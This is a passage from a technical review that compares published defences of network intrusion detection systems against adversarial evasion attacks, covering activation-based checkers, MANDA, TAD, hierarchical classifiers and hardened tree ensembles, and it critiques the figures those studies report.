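Pawlicki, Choras and Kozik (2020), in *Defending network intrusion detection systems against adversarial evasion attacks*, trained a second classifier to recognise altered flows from the activations they cause in the deep model. Pawlicki's doctoral thesis, *The Application of Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection* (2020), describes such an experiment in detail.

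The deep model had three hidden layers and classified 98.3% of CIC-IDS2017 flows correctly. Pawlicki altered 1,397 malicious flows with each of four attacks (FGSM, BIM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner), producing 5,588 altered flows. Pawlicki ran these and an equal number of unaltered flows through the deep model, recorded the outputs of all 102 neurons for each flow, and trained a classifier on those outputs to tell the two groups apart. The classifier detects altered flows but does not determine whether a flow is malicious.

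The test set contained another 5,588 altered flows among 543,661 unaltered ones. Pawlicki tried a neural network and a random forest as the classifier.

| Classifier of activations | Altered flows flagged | Unaltered flows flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 91% | 15% | 6% |
| Random forest | 99% | 9% | 11% |

The forest did better on every measure, but about nine in ten of its flags were still wrong. As with DLL-IDS, the share of correct flags would be even lower in real use, where altered flows are probably much rarer than the 1% in this test.

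The Carlini-Wagner attack hardly worked. The deep model missed 44 of the 1,397 unaltered training flows, about 1,300 after each of FGSM, BIM and PGD, and only 59 after Carlini-Wagner. The attacks had produced negative values in some features, and when Pawlicki replaced these with zeros, most of the Carlini-Wagner examples stopped evading the model. So the deep model would still have flagged about 29% of the adversarial flows from the four attacks. This doesn't much weaken the forest's result, because even if all its misses were flows that had misled the deep model, it would have caught about 98% of those.

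A bigger limitation is that the forest was tested on the same four attacks it was trained on. Discussing earlier proposals for a second classifier, Pawlicki also warns that an attacker can search for an input that misleads both at once. The warning applies equally to a classifier of activations. In *A Novel Method of Improving Intrusion Detection Systems Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Pawlicki, Uccello and colleagues later combined a committee of classifiers with the omission of some features.

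### Why a checker of activations is less independent

The deep model computes a list of activations h(x) from each flow x. Its answer is a function g(h(x)), and the checker's answer is another function c(h(x)). Because the checker receives only the activations, it gives the same verdict to any two flows with the same activations, however different their features are.

Suppose a layer has one neuron that adds two rescaled features. A malicious flow with the values 3 and 0 and a benign flow with the values 1 and 2 both produce an activation of 3, so no classifier of that activation can separate them. A decision tree that uses the features can separate them by testing whether the first feature is above 2. Real layers have many neurons, but they discard information too. Pawlicki's first layer turned several dozen features into 40 numbers, and ReLU set every negative number to zero. If the deep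 model discards the evidence that a flow is malicious, a checker that classifies its activations cannot recover it.

Sharing h also makes attacks easier. An attacker can use the deep model's gradient to move a malicious flow's activations towards those of a benign flow, which changes the input to both the deep model's last layer and the checker. A classical model that takes the features as input processes them differently from the deep model, so the attacker has to find a change that misleads both models.

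An attack on the deep model often leaves an unusual pattern in its hidden-layer activations, even when no single feature looks odd, which probably explains the forest's 99%. But the attacker in these tests had no reason to avoid leaving that pattern. The checker also needs retraining whenever the operator retrains the deep model.

Reading the features doesn't guarantee independence either, since both models may have learned the same fragile features.

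### MANDA: checking against nearby flows

In *MANDA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues use the deep model's outputs but not its hidden layers. They assume that an altered malicious flow has to stay close to other malicious flows if it is to do any harm. A model that classifies flows by their neighbours should therefore still label it malicious. From their description, this model appears to use label spreading, as DLL-IDS does.

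They then measure how far the two models disagree:

score = ‖p‖ + ‖q‖ − ‖p + q‖

Here p holds the class probabilities from the neighbour-based model, q holds those from the deep model, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. If p is (0.9, 0.1), the score is 0.004 when q is (0.8, 0.2) and 0.40 when q is (0.1, 0.9). The score is a graded version of the mismatch rule that Alkhowaiter and colleagues tested on images, applied to traffic.

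A second score measures how close a flow is to the deep model's decision boundary. Attacks that minimise the change to a flow tend to leave it just across the boundary, where a little random noise may push it back. Wang and colleagues add noise to the flow several times and measure how much the deep model's output varies. They then use a logistic regression on the two scores to decide whether to reject the flow as altered.

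For NSL-KDD, Wang and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer to separate denial-of-service traffic from normal traffic. The three attacks, which could change a feature by up to 5% of its range, cut the network's accuracy from 90.6% to between 42.7% and 64.3%. Wang and colleagues call these problem-space attacks because they fixed some features and kept correlated ones consistent. However, the attacks altered rows of data, not packets. They tested the detectors on successful adversarial examples and an equal number of unaltered flows. The table gives the percentage of altered flows that each detector caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered ones. Artifact is a rival detector.

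| Detector | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour-based score alone | 94.0 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| Noise score alone | 17.3 | 27.9 | 71.0 |
| Both scores (MANDA) | 92.9 | 98.0 | 95.9 |
| Artifact | 12.6 | 14.8 | 28.1 |

The paper's introduction reports that MANDA caught 98.41% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, but its results table gives 95.93%. The 98.41% figure is for the neighbour-based score under BIM. On this data set, checking for disagreement with a classical model gave slightly better results on its own than with the noise score added.

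The combination did help on CIC-IDS2017, where the deep model also had to name the type of intrusion. When set to catch 95% of the altered flows, MANDA wrongly flagged 6.7% of unaltered flows under FGSM, 7.0% under BIM and 2.5% under Carlini-Wagner. The neighbour-based score alone wrongly flagged 9.1%, 9.4% and 3.8%.

These rates are much better than the 77.8% accuracy of label spreading under the Carlini-Wagner attack in the DLL-IDS tests, which used the same kind of NSL-KDD traffic. But the measures differ, because Wang and colleagues started only from flows that the deep model had classified correctly, and they could set a threshold on the score instead of relying on the predicted label.

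The MANDA paper also tested an attacker who knows about the noise check and pushes altered flows well past the decision boundary. As the flows were pushed further, the AUC of the noise score fell from 0.93 to 0.90, while MANDA's stayed between 0.95 and 0.98. The attacker did not try to mislead the neighbour-based model, which was the stronger half of the defence.

### TAD: several detectors for one deep model

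In *TAD*, Debicha, Bauwens and colleagues (2022) put several detectors of altered flows at different points of a deep model. The detectors are neural networks, so no classical model is involved. Each starts as a copy of some of the deep model's layers, with new layers added, and is then trained on altered and unaltered flows.

An early test compared ways of reusing the deep model's layers. On FGSM examples from NSL-KDD, the detectors scored about 97% when the copied layers could change during training. They scored about 85% when the layers were frozen and they had to work from the deep model's own activations. In this experiment, a detector did better when it could process the features in its own way.

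Debicha and colleagues tried two layouts. The serial one is a single chain of three hidden layers, with a detector at each layer. The parallel one follows Kitsune. It splits the features into groups, gives each group its own network and detector, and uses another network to combine the groups' results. A fusion rule merges the detectors' outputs into one decision. The best rule, Dempster-Shafer combination, treats each output as a degree of belief, so more confident detectors have more influence.

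Debicha's doctoral thesis, *Protecting network intrusion detection systems from evasion attacks* (2023), contains the full results. Debicha defines "detection rate" as recall, but explains that a detector that labels every flow unaltered scores 50%. The figures must therefore be accuracies on test sets in which half the flows are altered, where 50% is no better than guessing.

In the serial layout, the detectors mostly gave the same answers, and combining them added at most one or two percentage points. In the parallel layout, single detectors averaged from 50% to 87%, because an attack may barely change some groups of features. Combining the parallel detectors gave 81.9% on NSL-KDD and 88.7% on CIC-IDS2017, averaged over every pairing of training attack and test attack.

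These averages do not show the large gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks. Detectors trained on a mixture of all four attacks scored between 88% and 100% on each of them. On both data sets, detectors trained only on FGSM scored 51% on Carlini-Wagner examples.

For comparison, Debicha and colleagues built a disagreement check from two deep models, one of them trained on adversarial examples as well as normal traffic. It averaged 71.7% on NSL-KDD and 74.1% on CIC-IDS2017, well below TAD. But when both defences were trained only on FGSM and tested against Carlini-Wagner on CIC-IDS2017, the disagreement check scored 70.6% and TAD 51.1%. Disagreement between two models may depend less on training on the same attack, though one result with two neural networks is weak evidence for that.

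### McCarthy's hierarchy of classifiers

A detector that identifies the type of intrusion can also split its decision into steps. In *Methods for Improving Robustness against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, McCarthy (2023) uses one neural network to choose a broad group of classes, then another, trained only on that group, to choose the final class. McCarthy expected this to be harder to attack because each network chooses among fewer classes, and an altered flow may have to cause errors in two networks.

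The main test used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 with 25 classes of 300 flows each. McCarthy computed adversarial examples against a surrogate with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes the few features that most influence the output. In the main setting it changed about one feature in 67. The average F1 under attack was 0.33 for a single network and 0.61 for the hierarchies. All seven ways of grouping the classes helped, including those that a clustering algorithm chose.

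These numbers have two problems. The hierarchies are scored with a variant of F1 that gives partial credit for choosing the right group, so some of the rise may come from the scoring. McCarthy also reports that 90.25% of the altered flows evaded the single network, which doesn't fit an F1 of 0.33. In that count, the network classified some flows correctly in only 6 of the 24 malicious classes, so the average F1 could not have exceeded about 0.14. Perhaps the 90.25% is the evasion rate against the surrogate.

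On a second data set, with five classes of traffic from internet-connected devices, a stronger version of the attack misled the single network on 58% of flows from one kind of password guessing, but misled the hierarchy on none of them. However, none of the automatically built hierarchies put benign traffic in its own group, so whether the system raises an alert can still depend on a single network in the lower level. That network also cannot correct a wrong choice of group. McCarthy acknowledges that a detector with only the classes "benign" and "malicious" has nothing to divide into groups.

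The attack targeted an ordinary classifier and transferred to the hierarchy. McCarthy discusses attacks designed for hierarchies, which exist for images, but didn't test one. McCarthy also built hierarchies from classical models, and tree ensembles generally did best.

### Classical models first, an autoencoder second

*Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual order. In the first layer, seven models classify each flow. Six are classical: a random forest, a decision tree, a bagging ensemble (models trained on random resamples of the data), nearest neighbours, linear discriminant analysis (which separates classes with a straight boundary) and gradient boosting. The seventh is a small neural network. A logistic regression, also classical, then combines their predictions.

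If this first layer labels a flow malicious, the decision is final. If it labels the flow benign, an autoencoder trained only on benign traffic checks it again and relabels it malicious if the reconstruction error exceeds the 95th percentile of errors on validation data. If those data are benign, the autoencoder alone raises a false alarm on about 5% of the benign flows it receives.

Soltani and colleagues used two attacks. One was FGSM, computed against a neural network. The other was a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to alter malicious flows while another learns to recognise them. They included adversarial examples in their own system's training data, but not in that of the comparison models. The table gives F1 in per cent.

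| Model | NSL-KDD, unaltered | GAN | FGSM | UNSW-NB15, unaltered | GAN | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours alone | 77.1 | 76.3 | 83.6 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Neural network alone | 78.9 | 71.5 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 78.6 | 79.2 |
| Full system | 84.2 | 77.2 | 89.2 | 73.6 | 79.8 | 78.1 |

The full system performs best on NSL-KDD. On UNSW-NB15, nearest neighbours alone does better than the full system in every column, without adversarial training. The FGSM columns are weak evidence about robustness, because the attack barely lowered the neural network's score, even though it was apparently computed against that network.

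The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. On NSL-KDD the first layer alone caught 72.4% of malicious flows. Adding the autoencoder raised this to 77.8%, adding adversarial training instead raised it to 90.3%, and adding both raised it to 93.0%. On UNSW-NB15 the autoencoder added less than 0.2 points with or without adversarial training. Most of the improvement came from training on the attacks used in the test.

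The gain on UNSW-NB15 seems to have come with many false alarms. The full system caught 99.97% of malicious flows there, but its accuracy on unaltered traffic was only 77.71%. If both figures describe the same system, nearly all its errors were false alarms. About 37,000 of the 82,332 test records are benign, so it would have raised an alert on roughly half of them.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Role of the second model | Uses the deep model's internals? | Attacks on traffic | What the attacker knows |
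|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawlicki | Forest flags altered flows | Yes, reads every activation | FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner | The deep model, not the forest |
| Wang and colleagues (MANDA) | Neighbour-based model and noise check flag altered flows | No, only its outputs | FGSM, BIM, Carlini-Wagner | The deep model, and in one test the noise check |
| Debicha and colleagues (TAD) | Several neural detectors flag altered flows | Yes, detectors start as copies of its layers | FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner | The deep model, not the detectors |
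| McCarthy | Lower-level network chooses a class within a group | No, each network trains separately | JSMA | The task and similar training data, through a surrogate |
| Soltani and colleagues | Autoencoder rechecks flows labelled benign | No | GAN, FGSM | A neural network and a few classical models, not the whole system |

These designs cannot be ranked by their reported scores, which measure different things. Pawlicki et al. and Wang et al. measure how many altered flows a detector recognises, Debicha et al. measure accuracy on half-altered test sets, and the other two mainly measure how well the system classifies traffic. Only MANDA has a classical model check a deep model from the flow's features, as secondary verification requires. Its good results depend on the classical model still classifying the altered flows as malicious.

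## Whether classical models withstand the same perturbations

MANDA and any other form of secondary verification need a classical model that is right on the inputs where the deep model is wrong. The classical model's accuracy on other inputs matters much less.

### How often both models fail

An altered malicious flow gets past the whole system only if it fools both models. The probability of that is

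P(both fooled) = P(deep fooled) × P(classical fooled | deep fooled)

The last term is the share of flows that fool the classical model among those that have already fooled the deep one.

Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 malicious flows. The deep model misses 500 of them, and the forest alone would miss 400. If their errors are independent, the forest misses 40% of the 500, so 200 flows pass both models and the forest catches the other 300. But if both models learned the same fragile features, the forest's errors will fall mostly on flows that the deep model also misses. If the forest misses 80% of the 500, then 400 flows pass both models and the forest catches only 100.

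A paper that reported each model's error rate separately would give the same two numbers, 50% and 40%, in both cases. Those rates still limit the share of flows that fool both models, which can't exceed the smaller rate or be less than the sum of the two rates minus 100%. For 50% and 40%, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 40%, which is little help. For 80% and 70%, it must be between 50% and 70%, so a check would fail on most of the flows that fool the deep model, however the errors overlap.

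### Transfer between kinds of model on images

Alkhowaiter and colleagues expected changes computed against a neural network to have little effect on a classical model. Seven years earlier, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, had tested this on handwritten digits. They trained a neural network, a logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, computed adversarial examples against each, and tested every set on all five models. The changes were similar in total size, except that those computed against the decision tree were about a tenth as large.

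The decision tree did worst. It misclassified between 47.2% and 89.3% of the adversarial examples, depending on which model they were made for, while the neural network misclassified between 0.8% and 38.3%. The tree therefore misclassified at least 47.2% of the examples made for the network. If the ranges include each model's results on its own examples, as they seem to, that is a larger share than the network itself misclassified.

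Papernot and colleagues also had the five models vote. The vote was still wrong on up to 44.1% of the adversarial examples, with the highest rate on those made for the logistic regression. These examples misled the support vector machine 91.4% of the time and the decision tree 87.4% of the time, so three of the five models were probably often wrong at once. The nearest-neighbour classifier resisted examples made for other kinds of model, which is consistent with the good results of label spreading in DLL-IDS. Combining model types can therefore help, but only if some of them resist such examples.

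Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, studied how individual adversarial examples transfer between models. They trained a convolutional network on the same digits and computed 100 different adversarial examples from each of 1,000 images. They then tested all 100,000 on 100 other networks, which differed from the original only in their random starting weights, and on 100 random forests.

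On average, an example fooled 8% of the networks and 74% of the forests. The two rates were only weakly correlated across examples (0.24). Katzir and Elovici conclude that an attacker cannot predict whether an example will fool an unknown model, and that transfer is therefore a poor tool for anyone who must avoid a failed attempt, such as a spy trying to stay hidden. The unpredictability matters less to an intruder who has thousands of flows to send and loses little when some of them raise alerts.

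The low correlation between the forests and the 100 other networks suggests that they err on different inputs, which would favor secondary verification. But every example fooled the original network by construction, so if that network were the deployed detector, 74% would be an estimate of P(classical fooled | deep fooled). The forest would have classified only about a quarter of the examples correctly. With ten classes, a mismatch check could still catch some of the rest, because the two models could choose different wrong classes, but with two classes they would always agree when both were wrong.

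The forests failed on examples that hardly affected other networks. The method Katzir and Elovici used places its examples just across the original network's decision boundary, and a network with slightly different weights has a slightly different boundary. Sharing the original network's boundary therefore can't explain why the forests failed. They may simply be sensitive to faint changes spread over the whole image. If so, random noise of the same size would also have misled them, but Katzir and Elovici report no such test. Either way, a classical model that fails on most altered inputs can't help check the network's decisions, even if its errors have different causes.

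### Fifteen detectors and one surrogate

Alatawi's comparison provides the same kind of evidence for network traffic, using 6.3 million flows from NF-UQ-NIDS with each feature rescaled to between 0 and 1. The surrogate was a neural network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. Eight attacks on it produced 205,224 altered malicious test flows, which Alatawi tried on the surrogate and on fourteen other detectors, most of them classical.

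Alatawi's recall figures cover altered and unaltered malicious flows together, but the paper also gives the number of each, so it is possible to separate the two. If R is the combined recall and R₀ the recall on the 230,879 unaltered flows, then

attack success rate = 1 − (436,103·R − 230,879·R₀) / 205,224

where 436,103 is the number of malicious flows of both kinds. For the random forest, with R = 0.65 and R₀ = 0.97, this gives 71%. The last column of the next table applies the limits on joint failure. It gives the lowest and highest possible share of the flows that fooled the surrogate that could also have fooled the second model.

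| Detector | Recall, unaltered | Attack success rate | Also fooled, given that the surrogate was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate network | 92% | 82% | |
| Random forest | 97% | 71% | 65% to 86% |
| Decision tree | 97% | 63% | 54% to 76% |
| XGBoost (gradient boosting) | 97% | 52% | 42% to 63% |
| Logistic regression | 78% | 45% | 34% to 55% |
| Second neural network | 91% | 32% | 18% to 39% |
| LightGBM (gradient boosting) | 98% | 25% | 9% to 31% |

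The published recalls have only two decimals, so the success rates could be off by nearly two percentage points. These rates also include flows that a detector would have missed without any attack.

A forest checking this surrogate would have caught between 14% and 35% of the flows that fooled it, while LightGBM would have caught between 69% and 91%. Although both are tree ensembles, the gap between them is larger than the gap between the forest and the network the attacks targeted. A second neural network, with a single hidden layer of 100 units, would also have been a much better checker than the forest. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that classical models are immune because they have no gradients.

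Some of LightGBM's greater resistance may come from labelling more traffic malicious. Its balanced accuracy and recall on unaltered traffic imply that it wrongly flags about 6% of benign flows, while the forest flags fewer than 1%. The second neural network also has a low false positive rate, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

Transfer also depended on the attack. PGD, FGSM and DeepFool were the most successful, with median success rates of 82% to 88% across the detectors, while the standard form of the Carlini-Wagner attack averaged 47%. Carlini-Wagner looks for the smallest change that fools its target, and such a change need not move a flow across another model's decision boundary. In the DLL-IDS tests, however, Carlini-Wagner examples did far more damage to logistic regression and support vector machines than FGSM examples did.

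Combining the detectors did not prevent evasion. Alatawi combined nine of the detectors that did best on unaltered traffic, including the surrogate, in three ways. A majority vote let through 60% of the altered flows, averaged probabilities let through 55%, and a further model trained on the nine outputs let through 52%. LightGBM alone let through less than any of the three. Against PGD, the combined systems let through 98% on average.

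The paper's summary figures can mislead. Its abstract gives the average attack success rate without defences as 41%, but the section on adversarial training gives 56%, and the recall figures also imply 56%. Alatawi ranks the detectors by a "Robustness Index", the average of balanced accuracy, F1 and one minus the attack success rate. The test set for the first two measures includes the altered flows, so each successful evasion lowers all three terms. On this index, a linear model that misses 18% of unaltered malicious flows scores about 0.73, while the forest, which misses 3%, scores 0.66.

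### A forest that failed before the network did

Raj and colleagues report the worst published result for a forest. They computed FGSM examples against their six-layer network and tested the forest on them. At ε = 0.01, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 95.5% for the network and from 99.98% to 26.8% for the forest. PGD at the same ε reduced the network's accuracy to 85.4% and the forest's to 26.9%.

Raising the budget tenfold hardly changed the forest's score, which is close to the share of benign flows in the test set (66,299 of 246,283, or 26.9%). A classifier that labelled every flow benign would get 26.9% accuracy and a weighted F1 of 0.114, and the forest's F1 was 0.116, so it seems to have labelled nearly everything benign. The paper's discussion describes brute-force traffic as the one category whose F1 stayed above 0.4, which doesn't quite fit this reading, but the totals are hard to explain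 otherwise.

A check that flags disagreements between these two models would mostly have flagged the network's correct decisions on altered malicious flows and accepted its errors. If the overall figures also hold for malicious flows alone, and an attacker alters 1,000 of them, the network labels about 955 malicious and 45 benign, while the forest labels nearly all of them benign.

The damage depends on how the operator handles disagreements between the two models. If the system raises an alert whenever either model labels a flow malicious, it keeps the 955 alerts and the forest adds nothing. If the forest's label replaces the network's, as the label from label spreading does in DLL-IDS, the system loses nearly all 955 detections and its detection rate falls from 95.5% to almost zero.

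Raj and colleagues attribute the forest's weakness to its thresholds. A tiny change near a threshold can send a flow down another branch of a tree, whereas a neural network's output changes gradually. They recommend deploying the network and advise against the forest, even for traffic that has only drifted over time.

Their choice of features may have made the thresholds unusually fragile. The 30 inputs include the Flow ID, the source and destination ports and the timestamp. A Flow ID identifies a single connection. The researchers converted it to an integer, so a small change in its value leads to an unrelated connection. The timestamp is a serious problem because the data set's makers staged the intrusions, so the time of a flow can nearly reveal its class. A forest can learn the exact time windows of the intrusions. If the timestamps have a standard deviation of one day, a change of 0.01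 standard deviations moves a flow by about 14 minutes, possibly out of the window of its intrusion.

The paper doesn't report how much the forest relied on the timestamp or the Flow ID, so this explanation is a guess. Inconsistent data preparation could also make the forest collapse immediately and get no worse as the budget grows, for example if it was trained on rows scaled differently from the altered ones. Running the forest again without the identifiers and the timestamp would show how much they matter.

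### Studies in which the forest held up

Zaro trained the forest without identifiers, ports or timestamps, and it was very hard to fool. Under a black-box attack that queried the forest's score and kept every change that lowered it, the forest still detected 99.8% of the malicious flows at ε = 0.5. Because this attack might step over the narrow regions between a tree's thresholds, Zaro added a search that tries values on either side of each threshold. With that search, the forest detected 99.7% at ε = 0.2 and 99.3% at ε = 0.5.

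Both searches change one feature at a time, so they might miss an evasion that needs several changes together. Zaro therefore also ran an exact search, which finds an evading combination within the budget if one exists. In that test, the forest still detected at least 99.8% of the flows at ε = 0.2.

A white-box attack on Zaro's convolutional network cut its detection rate to 22.0% at ε = 0.5, while attacks aimed directly at the forest got fewer than 1% of altered flows past it. A flow must fool the forest to fool both models, so a forest check would have stopped nearly every flow that evaded the network. This is the best case for secondary verification in the traffic literature, but it rests on a change that multiplies a typical feature by about five, which Zaro treats as a stress test, not a realistic attack.

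The result also covers only altered versions of intrusions that the forest had seen in training. When Zaro left one family of intrusions out of training at a time, the forest caught 76.2% of flows from the missing family on average, against 25.8% for the convolutional network. The forest missed far more of these new intrusions than altered old ones.

Other studies favour the forest less clearly. Heydari and Nyarko, in *Evaluating Network Intrusion Detection Models for Enterprise Security*, attacked a forest and a neural network trained on UNSW-NB15 with 150 steps of PGD, setting the budget as a share of each feature's range. At 1%, the smallest budget, the forest's accuracy fell from 87% to 70% and the network's from 79% to 50%. At 5% both were below 50%. The network was a weak baseline, with an AUC of only 0.77 before any attack. Heydari and Nyarko also don't explain how they computed gradient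 attacks for a forest.

*Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Attacks* (Ibraheem, Sanni-Akintunde and colleagues, July 2026) reports 99.80% accuracy on CIC-IDS2017 for a forest and 81% for a deep network, and presents this as evidence that the forest withstands FGSM and PGD. The abstract doesn't separate accuracy before an attack from accuracy after it, so the two figures may show only that the forest was the better classifier. They deserve little weight beside Zaro's tests.

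### Why the results conflict

The four traffic studies with the clearest measurements differ in almost every part of their set-up.

| Study | Source of the altered flows | Features | Scaling | Budget | Forest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues | A neural network | All 30, with Flow ID and timestamp | Standard deviations | 0.01 | Accuracy 26.8% |
| Heydari and Nyarko | Not explained for the forest | A budget for each feature | Share of each range | 0.01 | Accuracy 70% |
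| Alatawi | A neural network | Flow records from four data sets | 0 to 1 | Not stated | Attack success rate 71% |
| Zaro | A neural network and the forest itself | 42 of 82 alterable, no identifiers or timestamps | Logarithm, then standard deviations | Up to 0.2 | At least 99.7% detected |

The use of a surrogate network explains the least about why the studies' results differ. An attack computed directly against a forest should do more damage than one transferred from a network, yet Zaro's forest withstood direct attacks and the forests in two other studies failed under transferred ones.

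The scaling probably explains a good deal. A few flows carry enormous amounts of data, so the standard deviation of a byte count can be far larger than a typical value. Suppose the standard deviation is 1,000,000 bytes and a malicious flow contains 600. Under the scaling of Raj and colleagues, a change of 0.01 is 10,000 bytes, about seventeen times the size of the flow. Subtracting it would leave a negative number of bytes, which no real connection can have.

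Zaro takes logarithms first, so the budget limits the factor by which a value changes instead of the amount. At ε = 0.2 the typical factor is 1.9, which would move the 600 bytes to between about 320 and 1,140. That is a far smaller change than a budget of 0.01 allows under the other scaling. Rescaling by the range can allow even larger changes. If the largest flow in the data holds 100 million bytes, a budget of 0.01 allows a change of a million bytes.

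This also suggests why the network of Raj and colleagues withstood a change that ruined the forest's accuracy. In standardised units, flows of 600 and 900 bytes differ by only 0.0003, so a network, which computes a smooth function, barely distinguishes them. A tree uses only the order of the values, so it can separate them with a threshold between 600 and 900. The forest's near-perfect accuracy may have come from many such fine distinctions, which a change of 0.01 would erase. The network could not use these distinctions, so it would lose little accuracy.

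The choice of features affects the results in the same direction. Zaro's attacker could not change 40 of the 82 features, so a forest that uses all 82 still had a good deal of unaltered evidence. Raj and colleagues changed all 30 inputs, including the port numbers and the protocol.

The alert threshold may matter as well. If benign flows seldom get more than a few attack votes, a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, as Zaro's was, can be very low, and an attacker then has to make nearly every tree vote "benign". To evade a forest that picks the most popular of twelve classes, the attacker only needs "benign" to get more votes than any other class. Zaro doesn't report the threshold.

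No study varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain.

### Attacking and hardening tree ensembles

A forest's output changes only when a feature crosses one of its trees' thresholds, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. The attacker can instead find the smallest change that fools the forest by choosing which thresholds to cross. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, expressed this choice as an optimisation problem that standard solvers can handle. They proved that the problem is intractable in the worst case, but found the running times acceptable for the models that common training methods produce.

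Kantchelian and colleagues used the solver to compare models on a handwritten-digit task by the smallest change to an input that made each model misclassify it. Random forests and boosted trees had competitive accuracy but were consistently more brittle than linear models, a support vector machine and a three-layer neural network. They point out that boosted trees are extremely non-linear, so near-linear behaviour cannot be the only source of adversarial examples.

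Zaro's exact search uses the same method, and on traffic it found almost no changes that worked. The two results are compatible because one is about the smallest change that works, however large, and the other is about whether any change within a fixed budget works. The data also differ, and a forest can be easy to fool on digits but hard to fool on traffic if flows of different classes lie far apart in the features that the attacker controls. Robustness therefore depends on the model, features and traffic together, and a model without a gradient isn't necessarily robust.

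Defenders can train trees to resist evasion. Kantchelian and colleagues generated more than 11 million misleading digits while training a boosted-tree model and added them to its training data. The resulting model was the most robust in their comparison and lost no accuracy. In *Treant*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019) changed the learning algorithm instead, so that each step of building a tree minimises a loss that accounts for what an attacker could do to the training examples. They report ensembles that were accurate and "nearly insensitive to evasion attacks" on three public data sets.

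The gains have been smaller on network traffic. In *Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2019) used more than 20 million flows recorded at the Czech Technical University in Prague, some of them from computers infected with botnet software. They slightly increased a few features of the botnet flows and recomputed the features that depend on them. They did not use a model to choose the changes, so this attacker is weaker than any of those above. Even so, the ordinary forests' average recall fell from 96.8% to 25.7%.

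As a remedy, they train two forests in sequence. The first replaces each training flow's firm label with a probability, the share of its trees that vote "malicious". The second learns to predict those probabilities, which is meant to soften its thresholds.

| Detector | Recall, unaltered flows | Recall, altered flows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 96.8% | 25.7% |
| Forest retrained with some altered flows | 97.0% | 49.9% |
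| Two forests in sequence | 97.5% | 51.5% |

The sequence did better than the ordinary forest on 759 of 810 altered data sets, and it needed no altered flows for training. But it still missed nearly half of the altered flows, only slightly fewer than the retrained forest. If a deep model missed all of these flows, the ordinary forest would catch about a quarter of them as a checker and the hardened one about half. When Apruzzese and colleagues left out the alterable features altogether, recall on unaltered traffic fell to 89.7% and precision fell from 97.7% to 85.0%.

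Alatawi reports much larger gains from a defence called AR-NIDS. It trains an ensemble of LightGBM models on normal, malicious and altered flows. Another LightGBM model then identifies which attack method altered a flow. The average attack success rate fell to 3%, and balanced accuracy across the three classes was 98%. Seven of the eight attacks never succeeded. The eighth, ZOO, which estimates gradients by querying the model, succeeded 27% of the time.

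Those figures come from a defence whose 820,903 altered training flows were generated with the same eight attacks, surrogate and settings as the test flows. The second model identified the attack method correctly 97% of the time and made almost no mistakes on FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and ZOO, so each method leaves a recognisable pattern in the flows. The ensemble may have scored well by learning those patterns rather than by learning to recognise altered malicious traffic. Alatawi limits the claim to attacks that transfer from the surrogate and leaves unseen attack methods to future work.

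AR-NIDS also has no deep model to verify, since the trees make the whole decision.

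## Tests against attackers who know the defence

Most of the results so far come from attacks on a single model. An intruder who learns that a forest checks the deep model's decisions has reason to attack both.

### What a test on the deep model leaves out

Suppose an intruder can alter a malicious flow in 200 permitted ways that make the deep model label it benign, and the forest also labels 20 of those altered versions benign. An attack computed against only the deep model stops at one of the 200 without regard to the forest. If each is equally likely, the attack fools both models 10% of the time, so in a test on many such flows, the forest would catch 90% of those that fool the deep model. An attacker who knows about the forest searches for one of the 20 instead. If the search finds one for every flow, the two models together catch none of the altered flows.

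The usual test attacks only the deep model. It takes one permitted change that fools this model on a given flow and checks whether the change also fools the classical model. An adaptive attacker can succeed whenever any permitted change fools both models, so this test gives only a lower limit on what such an attacker could achieve.

Attack success also has an upper limit if the operator gets an alert whenever either model labels a flow malicious. Every evasion must then fool both models, so no attack on the pair can succeed more often than the best possible attack on the forest alone under the same constraints. The result of Zaro's exact search on the forest would therefore also limit attacks on any pair containing that forest, on the same data and within the same budget, whatever the attacker knew about the deep model.

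*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* also recommends that researchers construct an adaptive attack after they have completely specified the defence, and a new one if they then change the defence. It compares this final test to evaluating a model on its test data.

It also recommends trying several attacks on each input and counting the defence as beaten if any of them works. Traffic studies usually report each attack separately or average the results, which can hide a serious weakness. Alatawi's combined detectors, for example, let through nearly every flow altered with PGD, the attack that someone who knew the system would use, but their averages over all eight attacks looked much better.

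### The record on images

Four studies of image classifiers, published between 2017 and 2020, re-examined defences with attacks designed for each one.

| Study | Defences examined | Result | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner (2017) | 10 detectors | All evaded | One randomised detector forced much larger changes |
| He and colleagues (2017) | 3 combined defences | All evaded | Combining usually forced somewhat larger changes |
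| *Obfuscated Gradients* (2018) | 9 defences | 6 broken completely, 1 partly | 2 defences that train on adversarial examples |
| Tramèr and colleagues (2020) | 13 defences | All circumvented | A few kept part of their accuracy |

None of these defences paired a deep network with a forest that classifies the input directly, so their record mainly shows how misleading weak tests can be. Several of them do, however, resemble parts of the traffic systems.

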